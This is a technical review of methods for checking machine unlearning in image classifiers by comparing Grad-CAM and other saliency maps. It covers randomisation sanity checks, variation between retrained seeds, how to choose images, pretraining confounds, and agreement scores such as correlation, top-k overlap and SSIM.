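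This test requires an extra training run, which may be why it is less common, but it is arguably more relevant to unlearning. It compares two trained networks that differ only in what they learned. This is much closer to comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one than a test against random weights is.

### The objection that the pictures decide the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a saliency method should depend on the network but dispute the evidence against guided backpropagation. When a handwritten digit is the only object in an image, a trained network's saliency map should highlight it. A random network's map may highlight it too, because the network's filters still respond to strokes. The two maps can therefore be similar even if the method is not at fault. The same may happen with photographs of one centred object.

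They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the network learns and which pictures the analyst uses to test it. To separate the two, they average the effect of training over several tasks that could include the same picture:

Λ(x) = Σₜ Pr(t | x) · (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′))

S(x; M) is the saliency map of picture *x* for network *M*, Mₜ is a network trained on task *t*, and M′ is a random network. The original test considers only the natural task, such as naming the digit. If the map changes for some other task, the method responds to the network.

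In their redesigned tasks, the correct map differs from the obvious one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. A third placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On this task, a ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation map covered only the espresso, while the maps from a random network and from one not trained on the task covered both photographs. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed the test on all of these tasks.

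Yona and Greenfeld's results are good evidence that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but weaker support for using it to check unlearning. They mostly show example maps, and they did not test Guided Grad-CAM. Most unlearning papers also use ordinary pictures with one main object, and guided backpropagation barely changed under those conditions. The method has to respond on the pictures used in the comparison, so passing a test on another paper's networks and pictures is not enough.

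### Later revisions of the test

The original test also favours noisy maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of random, unrelated pixel values gets close to the best possible result when SSIM is the score. A noisy method therefore looks more sensitive than a smooth one, whether or not it explains the network better.

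They also show that a good map should sometimes change very little. Randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact, and anything those layers do not respond to cannot affect the output, whatever the weights above them. In the earlier worked example, random automobile weights could highlight the wheel, the headlight, both or neither, but the two empty cells would always stay at zero. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If one of two equal-sized groups of activations is ten times stronger than the other, the weaker group has about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomly weighted sum, according to the theorem of Binder and colleagues.

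ResNets complicate the test further because their skip connections carry signals around each block of layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the old ones and the maps hardly changed. This was the correct result, since the network was still doing much the same thing. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

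In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried randomising from the input upwards instead. Randomising a single layer from either end reduced the accuracy of a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18 to chance. The maps, including those of guided backpropagation, changed faster when randomisation started at the input. They also proposed two new versions of the test. The smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing maps, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The efficient version randomises the whole network at once and measures the rise in the map's entropy, using a histogram of its values.

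The efficient version takes little compute, but it seems a poor fit for unlearning, where the comparison is about location. A histogram ignores where the values are, so moving all the heat from a car to the sky could leave the result unchanged. All ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested, including Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, changed to some degree under randomisation, so they all passed if any change counts as a pass. If every method passes, the evaluation has to rely more on the size of the change.

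Recent papers still use the original idea. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) includes it as a complementary check and acknowledges the criticism. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) re-initialised ten randomly chosen layers in several networks and defined degradation as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. They found moderate to high degradation across five methods, including Grad-CAM. Most methods degraded more on ResNet-101 than on ResNet-18, but Grad-CAM did not. Ten layers are a much larger share of the smaller network, so the results for the two networks are hard to compare. Full randomisation would have avoided this.

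### A procedure for unlearning

The analyst first fixes the pictures, layer, target class, scaling and similarity score that the real comparison will use, because the test applies only to that combination, not to Grad-CAM in general. The analyst then copies the unlearned model, replaces all its weights with random ones and computes the maps again. The randomisation should include the values in the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel, as Adebayo and colleagues did. The score between each original map and its randomised counterpart shows how much the similarity falls. The analyst then repeats the test on the retrained model, since a method could respond well in one network and poorly in the other.

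The test needs several random copies of the network, because random networks differ from one another too. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of weather models, offers a good template. It uses five random seeds and, as controls, compares the maps of different random networks with each other and the maps with the input itself. In an unlearning check, high agreement between the maps of two random networks would mean that the picture or the architecture produces the match. An edge map of each picture is another useful control.

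Some Grad-CAM maps from randomised networks will be blank. Correlation with a blank map is undefined, so the analyst should report how many there were instead of silently dropping them. Randomising the head alone is also useful when an unlearning procedure may have changed little else. For a last-layer map, this shows how much of the pattern comes from the features, regardless of how the head uses them.

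None of these papers provides an agreed cutoff. If randomisation barely changes the maps of either model, the analyst should reject the method, or at least that combination of layer and score, before looking at any comparison between the unlearned and retrained models. Trying other scores after seeing that comparison would make it too easy to find one that gives the desired answer. If the maps do change, their remaining similarity to the randomised maps is a useful baseline. Suppose an unlearned model's maps have a correlation of 0.55 with those of its own randomised copies. A correlation of 0.60 with the retrained model's maps is then weak evidence of a match, but it would be much stronger evidence if the correlation with the randomised copies were 0.05.

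Full randomisation also changes a network far more than unlearning does. A saliency method may produce different maps when every weight is random, yet fail to distinguish a network trained on the forget set from one that was not. If the budget allows, comparison with a network trained on shuffled labels is a harder test.

### Sensitivity is not faithfulness

A method that used the network's weights to generate random dots would pass the original weight test because its maps would change completely with the weights, but the maps would explain nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats passing the weight and label tests as necessary but not sufficient for a method to be informative.

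Tests of faithfulness instead measure how the class score changes when the highlighted regions are removed. Binder and colleagues replaced the regions that each map rated highest with blurred patches and recorded how far the score dropped. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than plain gradients, although guided backpropagation does worse on the weight-randomization test. Blurred pictures are unlike anything in the training data, so this test isn't decisive either. But the two tests disagree enough that passing the weight-randomization test should not count as evidence that a heatmap shows what the network used. An unlearning study could add that evidence by running the blurring test on both the unlearned and the retrained model, which needs no further training.

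## Choosing networks and images, and measuring how much retrained networks differ

Suppose the Grad-CAM maps of an unlearned model and a retrained model have an average correlation of 0.6 on the forgotten images. This is a poor result if two retrained models usually reach 0.9 with each other, but as good as can be expected if they usually reach 0.6. If the original model, which has forgotten nothing, also reaches 0.6 with the retrained model, the score is no evidence of unlearning. Interpreting one score therefore requires several more networks, and the choice of images also matters.

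### Which networks to compare

The analyst needs several retrained models with the same architecture, retain set and training recipe but different random seeds. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The *seed spread* is how much these models' saliency maps differ from one another. It limits how closely an unlearned model's maps can be expected to match theirs.

The opposite benchmark is the original model's agreement with the retrained models, which is the score a procedure would get if it left the network unchanged. If that score is as high as the agreement among the retrained models, the check cannot detect a failure to unlearn, so there is no point in running it on the unlearned model.

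Another useful control is the original model fine-tuned on the retain set, because any further training changes the weights and may therefore change the maps. If the fine-tuned model matches the retrained ones as well as the unlearned model does, the special steps of the unlearning method have not visibly improved the match. The control should use the same learning rate and number of updates as the unlearning method. Fine-tuning on the retain set is itself a simple unlearning method, so this control is not neutral. Fine-tuning a second copy on all the data, including the forget set, would show what extra training does when nothing is left out.

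| Pair of networks | What their agreement measures |
|---|---|
| Two retrained models | The seed spread, and so the highest score worth expecting |
| Original and retrained | The score for doing nothing |
| Fine-tuned and retrained | The score for ordinary training on the retain set |
| Unlearned and retrained | The result under test |
| Original and unlearned | How far unlearning moved the maps, in any direction |

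Unlearning also needs to be repeated, because many unlearning procedures are random and each run starts from an original model trained with a particular seed. The evaluation procedure in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) therefore trains the original model several times, runs the unlearning method several times from each copy, and averages the results over all the unlearned models. Nine runs from a single original would take less compute than three runs from each of three originals, but they would show only how the method behaves on that one network.

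Training the original and retrained models differently can make the comparison misleading. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues trained their original model for 50 epochs (passes through the data) and their retrained model for 35. The original reached 89.87% accuracy on test pictures and the retrained model 85.91%. Part of this gap may come from the retrained model having fewer pictures to learn from, but some may come from its shorter training. The two models' saliency maps could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the forget set.

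Sharing a seed is a less obvious problem. If the retrained model starts from the same random weights as the original, the two may agree because of those shared weights. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) gives an extreme example. It used gradient saliency to select molecular features related to heat stress in corals. When only the seed changed, the selected features overlapped no more than random selections would, with a stability index between 0.00 and 0.06. When the starting weights stayed the same and the training samples changed, the index was between 0.13 and 0.30, so the starting weights mattered more than the data. Networks trained on tens of thousands of photographs should depend much less on their starting weights, but giving every retrained model a fresh seed takes no extra compute.

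### Which pictures to use

The forget set is the obvious group of images to start with. The original model trained on these images and the retrained models did not, so any effect of that training on the saliency maps should be largest here. But a score on this group alone is hard to interpret, because it mixes the effect of forgetting with all other differences between the two networks.

The second group is pictures of the forgotten class that no network trained on, usually from the test set. In class forgetting, they show whether the result holds for the whole class. A method that works directly on the forget set might change the maps of pictures in that set more than the maps of new pictures from the same class.

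In sample forgetting, test pictures serve as a comparison group for the forget set. The retrained models were trained on neither group. If the forget set is a random sample, the two groups are interchangeable for these models, and two retrained models should agree about equally on both. The same should hold for an unlearned and a retrained model if unlearning has worked. Suppose their maps have an average correlation of 0.62 on test pictures but 0.55 on forgotten ones. The seed spread affects both figures, so it cannot easily explain the gap, and the likelier cause is that the unlearned model still treats the forgotten pictures differently. This comparison within one pair of networks seems more sensitive than the plain score.

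Comparing saliency maps on retained images helps check for general damage, because every network trained on those images and unlearning was supposed to leave the network's handling of them unchanged. If, on these images, an unlearned model's maps agree with the retrained models' maps much less than the retrained models' maps agree with each other, then either unlearning has disturbed the whole network or the training recipes differ. Low agreement on the forget set would then be weak evidence about forgetting.

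An average over all retained pictures can hide damage to the few that resemble forgotten ones. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues built a separate test set of these near neighbours. They ran every picture through the original model, took the 512 numbers it computes as features, and compared these lists by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists point in the same direction. For each forgotten picture, they kept the most similar retained picture of the same class. The 5,000 forgotten pictures produced 4,575 neighbours because some shared the same one. They used the set to measure accuracy, but it would work equally well for saliency maps.

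In class forgetting, the analyst has to drop the same-class condition because the retain set has no pictures of the class. The nearest neighbours of forgotten automobiles will then probably include many trucks. A fixed "truck" map is also easiest to interpret on pictures of trucks, since all the networks trained on them under that label. If the truck maps of real trucks changed after unlearning, a change in the truck maps of automobiles may be a side effect of the same disturbance.

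The analyst should choose the images in each group at random, before seeing any maps, and use the same number in each group. Hand-picked heatmaps can only illustrate a result, not establish it, because when maps vary widely between random seeds, it is easy to find a few images on which any two networks agree.

### Why sample forgetting gives the check little power

The *power* of a statistical test is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Here the effect is a failure to unlearn, and the check can detect it only if the original model's maps differ from the retrained models' maps by more than the seed spread, which may not happen in sample forgetting.

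The retrained model has still learned the classes, so it labelled 86.32% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. It very likely classifies an unfamiliar horse using the same features as the original model. If so, both models' saliency maps for the correct class highlight roughly the same part of the picture, and an unlearning procedure that left the original model unchanged would pass the comparison.

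How much a network depends on having seen a given picture is its *memorisation score*. In the definition that Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues quote, this is the probability that a network trained on all the data labels the picture correctly, minus the probability that a network trained without it does so:

mem(x) = Pr[correct on *x*, trained with *x*] − Pr[correct on *x*, trained without *x*]

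Suppose an analyst trains ten networks with a given picture and ten without it. If the picture shows a typical horse, all ten networks trained with it might label it correctly, along with nine of those trained without it, for a score of 0.1. For an odd picture, such as a horse photographed from above, the counts might be ten and two, for a score of 0.8. Unlearning has much to change only for pictures of the second kind. The definition leaves out one picture at a time, but an analyst can apply the same subtraction to a whole forget set. If the original CIFAR-10 model labelled all its training pictures correctly, as the retrained model did with its own training pictures, the average score for the forgotten pictures would be about 0.14.

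Averaging then dilutes the effect further. Suppose two retrained models have an average correlation of 0.70, and the original model matches them equally well on the 86% of forgotten pictures that a retrained model gets right but reaches only 0.40 on the other 14%. The original model's overall average is 0.86 × 0.70 + 0.14 × 0.40, or about 0.66. The gap between no unlearning and perfect unlearning is then only 0.04, which could be hidden if the average varies by a few hundredths from seed to seed. Even 0.40 may be too low, because the map for the true label can highlight the object when the network prefers another label.

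Choosing memorised pictures makes it more likely that the retrained networks' maps will differ from the original's. In the CIFAR-10 example, the retrained model mislabelled 13.68% of the forgotten pictures, or 684, which is plenty for a comparison. The analyst should select the pictures with one group of retrained models and compare maps with another. Some pictures will be selected only because one network happened to get them wrong, and reusing that network would exaggerate its difference from the original.

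If the original model still matches the retrained models as well as they match each other, the test had no power on these data. A high score for the unlearned model should then not be reported as a success, because the original model would have scored the same. Class forgetting usually leaves more room for a difference, since the retrained model has never learned the class, but this too depends on the target class. For example, maps for the truck class on images of automobiles could look much the same in the original and retrained models, so the analyst should compare those two models first.

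### How much the maps of retrained networks differ

The best measurements of how much saliency maps vary between training seeds come from general research on the reliability of explanations, and none of them involves unlearning. In all of this work, networks with nearly equal accuracy can have clearly different maps, but how much the maps differ depends heavily on the saliency method, the data and the score.

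In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues trained two pairs of InceptionV3 networks, one pair on chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and the other on X-rays labelled for pneumonia, with the networks in each pair performing about equally well. They compared each pair's maps from eight saliency methods using SSIM, which scores the similarity of local patterns, and counted a method as repeatable if its average score was above 0.5. Grad-CAM scored above 0.5 on pneumonia but below it on pneumothorax.

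XRAI was the most repeatable method, with scores of 0.643 and 0.836. It divides the picture into segments and ranks them by their total attribution from integrated gradients. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture, was the least repeatable. Arun and colleagues also measured two other similarities for comparison.

| Method and data | Two trained networks, same X-ray | One trained network, different X-rays | Trained and fully randomised network, same X-ray |
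|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.643 | 0.631 | 0.814 |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.836 | 0.646 | 0.723 |
| Grad-CAM, pneumothorax | below 0.5 | 0.435 | 0.430 |
| Grad-CAM, pneumonia | above 0.5 | 0.542 | 0.369 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | 0.176 | 0.314 | 0.565 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.270 | 0.315 | 0.253 |

On pneumothorax, two networks' XRAI maps of the same patient were barely more alike than one network's maps of different patients, and less alike than the maps of a trained network and a random one. Much of XRAI's repeatability must therefore come from the image and the method, and in an unlearning study it could make almost any two networks appear to match. Low variation between seeds is an advantage only if the method has also passed a randomisation test, as Grad-CAM did on both datasets.

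The 0.5 cutoff also looks lenient, judging by the table. On pneumonia, Grad-CAM maps of different patients already had an average similarity of 0.542, so two networks could pass with a score of 0.52 even if their maps of the same X-ray were no more alike than maps of two unrelated X-rays. Comparing maps of different images takes almost no extra work, and an unlearning study could report their average similarity next to the seed spread.

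Arun and colleagues had only one pair of networks for each dataset, so their figures cannot be used to estimate how much the spread varies from pair to pair. They also point out that Grad-CAM's final grid was only 10×10 in these networks, so a change in one cell alters a large patch of the map, which may exaggerate the differences. The choice of score also matters. In their shorter *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), they used rank correlation on the pneumonia data and found Grad-CAM the most consistent method between two different architectures, although the maps from two trainings of InceptionV3 still looked considerably different.

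#### What a consistency of 33% means

*Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) reports often-quoted consistency scores of about 33% for deep networks and 94% for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers that compare each new example with stored training examples. These scores don't measure how much the heatmaps overlap.

Watson and colleagues trained the same architecture several times, changing only the seed, the order of the data or the dropout setting (dropout switches off random parts of a network during training). For each pair of networks, they collected saliency maps for many pictures and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to identify which network produced each map. *Separability* is 0 when the classifier's accuracy is 50%, the level expected from guessing, and 1 when it is 100%. Consistency is one minus the average separability,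 so a consistency of 33% means the classifier was right about 83% of the time, and 94% means it was right about 53% of the time.

Separability therefore depends on whether each network leaves a recognisable pattern in its maps. If one network's maps were always very slightly brighter in the top-left corner, the classifier could tell the two networks apart perfectly, and consistency would be zero even if the maps matched everywhere else. But if two networks highlighted different regions in every picture, with no regular pattern for a linear classifier to learn, their consistency would be high.

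The 33% and 94% consistency figures also come from different data. The 33% is for DenseNet-121 networks detecting fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, using SHAP, a method that estimates each input's contribution by comparing outputs with and without it. With integrated gradients, consistency was 17%. The 94% is for support vector machines on handwritten digits. On the same digits, single neural networks scored between 0 and 7%, and an ensemble of ten scored 22%, so the gap between deep networks and kernel methods is wider than the difference between 33% and 94%. This is probably because training a support vector machine is a convex problem with one best solution, so the order of the data makes little difference.

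Watson and colleagues argue that the inconsistency comes from the networks rather than the saliency methods, because standard measures of explanation quality were only weakly related to consistency. They did not test Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps might be harder to tell apart. For unlearning, the main drawback of separability is that retrained networks can already reach its maximum. Two ResNet-18s trained on digits with different seeds were perfectly separable, so an unlearned model could not score worse than a second retrained one.

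#### Differences that remain when predictions agree

Two networks may have different maps because they give different answers. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, ruled out this explanation by comparing maps only on images where both networks predicted the same class. (The "Rashomon effect" is the existence of many different models that perform about equally well.) They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks in each of four settings, on CIFAR-10 and on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. The settings varied only the starting weights, only the order of the data, only the dropout, or all three.

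They scored agreement between two maps as the share of the top 5, 10, 20 or 25% most relevant inputs that the maps had in common. They made the maps with plain gradients, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the change in output. Networks that predicted the same class still differed in which inputs their maps ranked highest. Varying the starting weights generally reduced the overlap more than varying the data order or the dropout, but this difference was much weaker on images than on tables of numerical data, where it was clear. Fixing the starting weights of image networks may therefore not remove much of the variation between seeds.

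Stricter matching on accuracy did not help either. On the picture datasets, the overlap hardly changed whether Apicella and colleagues kept only the networks within 0.1 percentage points of the best one or accepted any within 3 points. Near-identical accuracy between unlearned and retrained models therefore does not establish that their maps should agree.

The networks differed more in their predictions than in their accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks averaged about 86% accuracy, with a standard deviation of half a point or less, yet for up to about half of the test pictures, at least two of the networks compared gave different labels. That figure grows with the number of networks, and any two with 86% accuracy can disagree on at most 28% of the pictures. Still, an analyst who compares maps only where predictions match should expect to exclude a noticeable share of the pictures because of seed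 differences alone. The share excluded when comparing two retrained models is the right baseline for the share excluded when comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one.

Apicella and colleagues also tested how the precision of such estimates depends on the number of networks. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of networks and estimated the share whose accuracy came within a given distance of the best. The typical standard deviation of this estimate was 0.097 with 10 networks, 0.046 with 50 and 0.032 with 100. Estimates of map agreement may need fewer networks to become precise, but a seed spread calculated from two or three networks is clearly rough.

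Five retrained models seem a sensible minimum for small networks. They make ten pairs, though these are not independent, because one unusual network affects four of them. Fan and colleagues needed 43 minutes to retrain a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so retraining five would take about three and a half hours. An analyst who can retrain only two should still report how well they agree.

#### Averaging over pictures

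Some of the spread between retrained networks disappears when the analyst compares the regions each network relies on in general, rather than individual maps. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, studied networks that had learned to rely on misleading cues, such as a person's gender when predicting hair colour. They divided each Grad-CAM map into blocks, ranked the blocks by average heat and took each block's median rank over the whole test set. Correlations between these profiles of median ranks remained stable when they retrained the networks with new seeds.

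They also controlled for a third network by removing the part of two networks' profiles that the third network's profile could predict, then correlating what was left. For unlearning, the two networks could be the original and the unlearned model, with a retrained model as the third. A strong remaining correlation would mean that the unlearned model shares a pattern with the original that the retrained model lacks. Because the unlearned model descends from the original, some of that pattern could simply reflect the original's random seed, so the same calculation on retained images would be a necessary control.

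The method needs pictures in which the same block always covers roughly the same thing. Cropped faces and chest X-rays meet this condition, but CIFAR-10 does not. Averaging also removes what is particular to each picture, so it is a poor way to find traces of a few memorised photographs, though it could help when the forget set is a whole class of aligned pictures.

### Agreement through shared pretraining

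Very high agreement between seeds is possible, but the clearest example comes from networks that share most of their weights. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, predicted how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures. They took six networks already trained on other pictures, froze the feature layers, and trained only a small new head on each. They repeated this ten times per network, each time with new starting weights for the head and a new split of the data.

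For four of the six networks, the Grad-CAM maps from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99. The averages for EfficientNetB3 and DenseNet161 were 0.85 and 0.78. These figures look far better than those from the chest X-rays, but here the channels came from frozen layers and were identical for every seed. Only the channels' weights in the map could vary, along with which channels Re Depaolini and Hasson removed beforehand because the predictions improved without them. The result shows that different heads tend to use the same features in similar ways, but not that separately trained features would be similar.

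Even with shared features, the hottest regions could move. Re Depaolini and Hasson measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in two maps, as a share of the pixels in the top 5% of either map. The overlap averaged 0.77 for ResNet152, despite its correlation of 0.99, and only 0.41 for DenseNet161. Stable maps also did not come with stable predictions. The two VGG networks had nearly identical maps from seed to seed but less consistent predictions than DenseNet161.

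Agreement was much lower between architectures. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each network's ten maps and compared the averages. The Grad-CAM correlations were weak to moderate, and the VGG networks differed from the rest. Another method masks small patches of the picture and records the change in the prediction. Its correlations were close to zero except between the two VGG networks, where they reached 0.35. An unlearned and a retrained model have the same architecture, so these low figures are not a benchmark for them. But together with the figures of 0.99, they suggest that shared features can account for much more of the agreement than a shared task does.

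Unlearning studies face the same problem whenever all their networks start from the same pretrained weights. According to *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), such networks have similar features and weights, and stay in the same *basin*, a connected region of weight settings with low error. The survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) notes that networks that start from random weights end up in different basins, with different features and different mistakes. However, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models with the same pretraining can also settle into a small set of different basins. Arun and colleagues' networks started from shared ImageNet weights too, and their maps still varied considerably, but training then changed the whole network.

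Pretraining can also make the retrained model a poor standard for comparison. ImageNet, the usual source of pretrained weights, contains many photographs of cars. If an analyst retrains an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10 without automobiles, the network will still have been trained on images of cars, though not on the forget set. Its features will represent cars well, as will those of the original and unlearned models. All three may then highlight the same parts of a car because they inherited the same features, regardless of what the unlearning procedure did. Pretrained networks are common in the field. Gao and colleagues, for example, include ImageNet-pretrained vision transformers in their experiments.

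Features inherited from pretraining raise all the agreement scores, so comparing the original model with the retrained models will usually reveal the problem. An analyst who reports only the agreement between the unlearned and the retrained model would mistake the effect of these features for successful unlearning. On small datasets, the simplest solution is to train every network from random weights. If that would lower accuracy too much, the analyst can remove the forgotten class from the pretraining data as well, or add a few retrained models that start from different pretrained weights. If agreement drops sharply with the new starting weights, much of the earlier agreement probably came from the pretraining.

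## Scoring agreement and setting a threshold

Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues compared the Grad-CAM maps of their original, unlearned and retrained models by eye, on three pictures. A comparison over hundreds of pictures needs a score for each pair of maps and a threshold for deciding when the average score is high enough. A poorly chosen score or threshold can make failed unlearning look successful, or the reverse.

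### One pair of maps, several scores

Take two maps of six cells each:

A = (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0, 0, 0)

B = (0.8, 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0.1)

Both maps have nearly all their heat in the first two cells. They differ in which of those cells is hotter and in where the small amount of remaining heat lies.

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely the values of two maps rise and fall together:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

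The averages ā and b̄ are both 0.3, the top of the fraction is 0.90 and the bottom is 0.92, so r is about 0.98. Multiplying a map by a positive constant doesn't change r. This helps when two networks differ in the overall size of their scores, but a map at 1% of its former strength still correlates perfectly with the old one, so the raw peaks should be reported with r. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, studied eight scores for maps of where people look in pictures. They note that Pearson correlation penalises extra heat and missing heat equally, so it cannot distinguish them. Pearson correlation also depends mainly on the contrast between hot and cold areas. Although r is about 0.98 for the full maps, the correlation between A and B over the first two cells alone is −1.

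*Spearman correlation* applies the same formula to ranks. Counting from the coldest cell, A's ranks are (6, 5, 4, 2, 2, 2) and B's are (5, 6, 2, 2, 2, 4). The three zeros in each map share places 1 to 3, so each gets the average, 2. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, describes this treatment of ties. The result is 10.5/15.5, or about 0.68. Most of the drop comes from the faint 0.1, because its move from the third cell to the sixth changes two ranks by two places each. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) includes a common shortcut, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference in rank and *n* the number of cells. The shortcut is exact only without ties, and here it gives 0.71.

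*Top-k overlap* is the share of the *k* hottest cells that two maps have in common:

overlap = |Topₖ(A) ∩ Topₖ(B)| / k

The fraction of top-*k* cells that A and B share is 2/3, or 0.67, for *k* = 3 and 1 for *k* = 2. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) call this *feature agreement* in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They based it on interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation. Their stricter *rank agreement* counts a shared cell only if it has the same position in both rankings, so A and B score 0 at *k* = 3.

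*Intersection over union* (IoU) divides the number of shared cells by the number of cells in either set, which gives 2/4, or 0.5. When both sets have *k* cells, IoU equals overlap/(2 − overlap), so the two scores carry the same information on different scales. If the analyst keeps every cell above half the maximum, both maps keep only the first two cells and IoU is 1. Anyone reporting IoU therefore has to state how they chose the cells. Overlap scores also don't measure how hot the chosen cells are, so *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023) reports Pearson correlation as well as the overlap between the top 5% of each map.

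The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) works on small windows of the two maps. Within each window it combines the means μ, the variances σ² and the covariance σ_AB:

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

For maps scaled from 0 to 1, the usual constants are C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. The standard window is 11×11 pixels, although Adebayo and colleagues used 5×5. The final score is the average over all window positions. If all six cells are treated as a single window, A and B have equal means and variances, so the formula almost reduces to Pearson correlation and gives a score of 0.98.

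Overlap scores cannot measure how far a hot spot has moved. Once two hot spots no longer overlap, IoU is zero whether they are neighbours or in opposite corners. Bylinskii and colleagues make the same criticism of most of the scores they studied. The exception is the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest total of heat moved times distance needed to turn one map into the other. It takes more computation, but hardly any more on a grid of 16 or 49 cells.

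### Blank areas, ties and coarse grids

Large areas that are blank in both maps raise SSIM, because a window that is blank in both scores exactly 1. Suppose each map has one hot spot that covers a tenth of the windows, and the two hot spots are in opposite corners. Eight-tenths of the windows are blank in both maps and the rest score close to 0, so the average SSIM is about 0.8, even though the maps' Pearson correlation is about −0.1 and their IoU is zero.

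*Understanding SSIM* (Nilsson and Akenine-Möller, 2020) shows that SSIM is also very sensitive to faint differences near zero. A uniform patch with the value 0 in one map and 0.1 in the other scores about 0.01, while a patch with the values 0.9 and 1.0 scores 0.99. A slight difference in background level between two networks' maps could therefore lower the score more than a real difference in the hot region.

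Blank areas cause a different problem for Spearman correlation, because all the zeros tie. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) points out that frequent ties strongly affect the coefficient and derives its highest and lowest possible values. If unlearning shrinks map B to a single hot cell at A's peak, the Spearman correlation with A is 0.70, the highest value any single hot cell could give. *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (2025) concludes that the correlation alone is not enough to judge how strong such an association is. Ties also affect top-k overlap. A and B have only three cells above zero, so at *k* = 4 the software has to fill the last place with an arbitrary blank cell.

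Most of these zeros come from the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM. The simplest remedy seems to be to score every network's maps before that step and use ReLU only for the pictures in the paper. Correlations can then be computed even for maps that ReLU would have turned blank. But the score now includes evidence against the class, so the analyst should check that the main result also holds with ReLU.

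Enlarging a 4×4 grid to the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture adds no information, so almost any correlation will appear significant in a test that treats the pixels as independent observations. Chance agreement is also common with only 16 cells, since two maps that rank them at random share at least two of their top four about 24% of the time. When a 7×7 grid is enlarged to 224×224 pixels, an 11-pixel SSIM window is much smaller than one cell, so it mostly compares slopes created by interpolation. Coarseness can also hide real differences. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that coarseness keeps Grad-CAM maps structurally similar even after the network is randomised.

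Agreement scores for Grad-CAM should be computed on the raw grid. Standard SSIM won't work there because its window is larger than the grid. A reasonable default is to report both Pearson correlation and top-k overlap, and to choose one as the main score before seeing any results.

### Why a fixed cut-off fails

A cut-off of 0.5, such as Arun and colleagues used for SSIM on chest X-rays, has no general meaning. Human eye movements illustrate this because the correct match for one person's map is known to be the map of another person looking at the same picture. Bylinskii and colleagues compared each person's map with the combined map of everyone else, and did the same for two crude substitutes, a blob in the centre of the picture and a map of where people had looked in a different picture. They used Pearson correlation and *histogram intersection*, which scales each map to a total of 1 and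 adds up the smaller of the two values in every cell.

| Compared with the other viewers' map | Pearson correlation | Histogram intersection |
|---|---|---|
| One real viewer | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Map from a different picture | 0.20 | 0.34 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, a real viewer barely passes on one score and fails on the other, where the blob does better.

Noise also lowers agreement between networks that rely on the same regions. If every map consists of a shared pattern plus unrelated noise with the same variance as the pattern, the expected correlation is only about 0.5. Binder and colleagues extend their result on noise and SSIM to Spearman correlation and squared error, so a low score on any of the three may reflect noise as well as real change. They also note that dividing a map by its maximum adds variation, because the maximum depends on a single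 extreme value. For scores that depend on scale, they divide by the map's root mean square instead.

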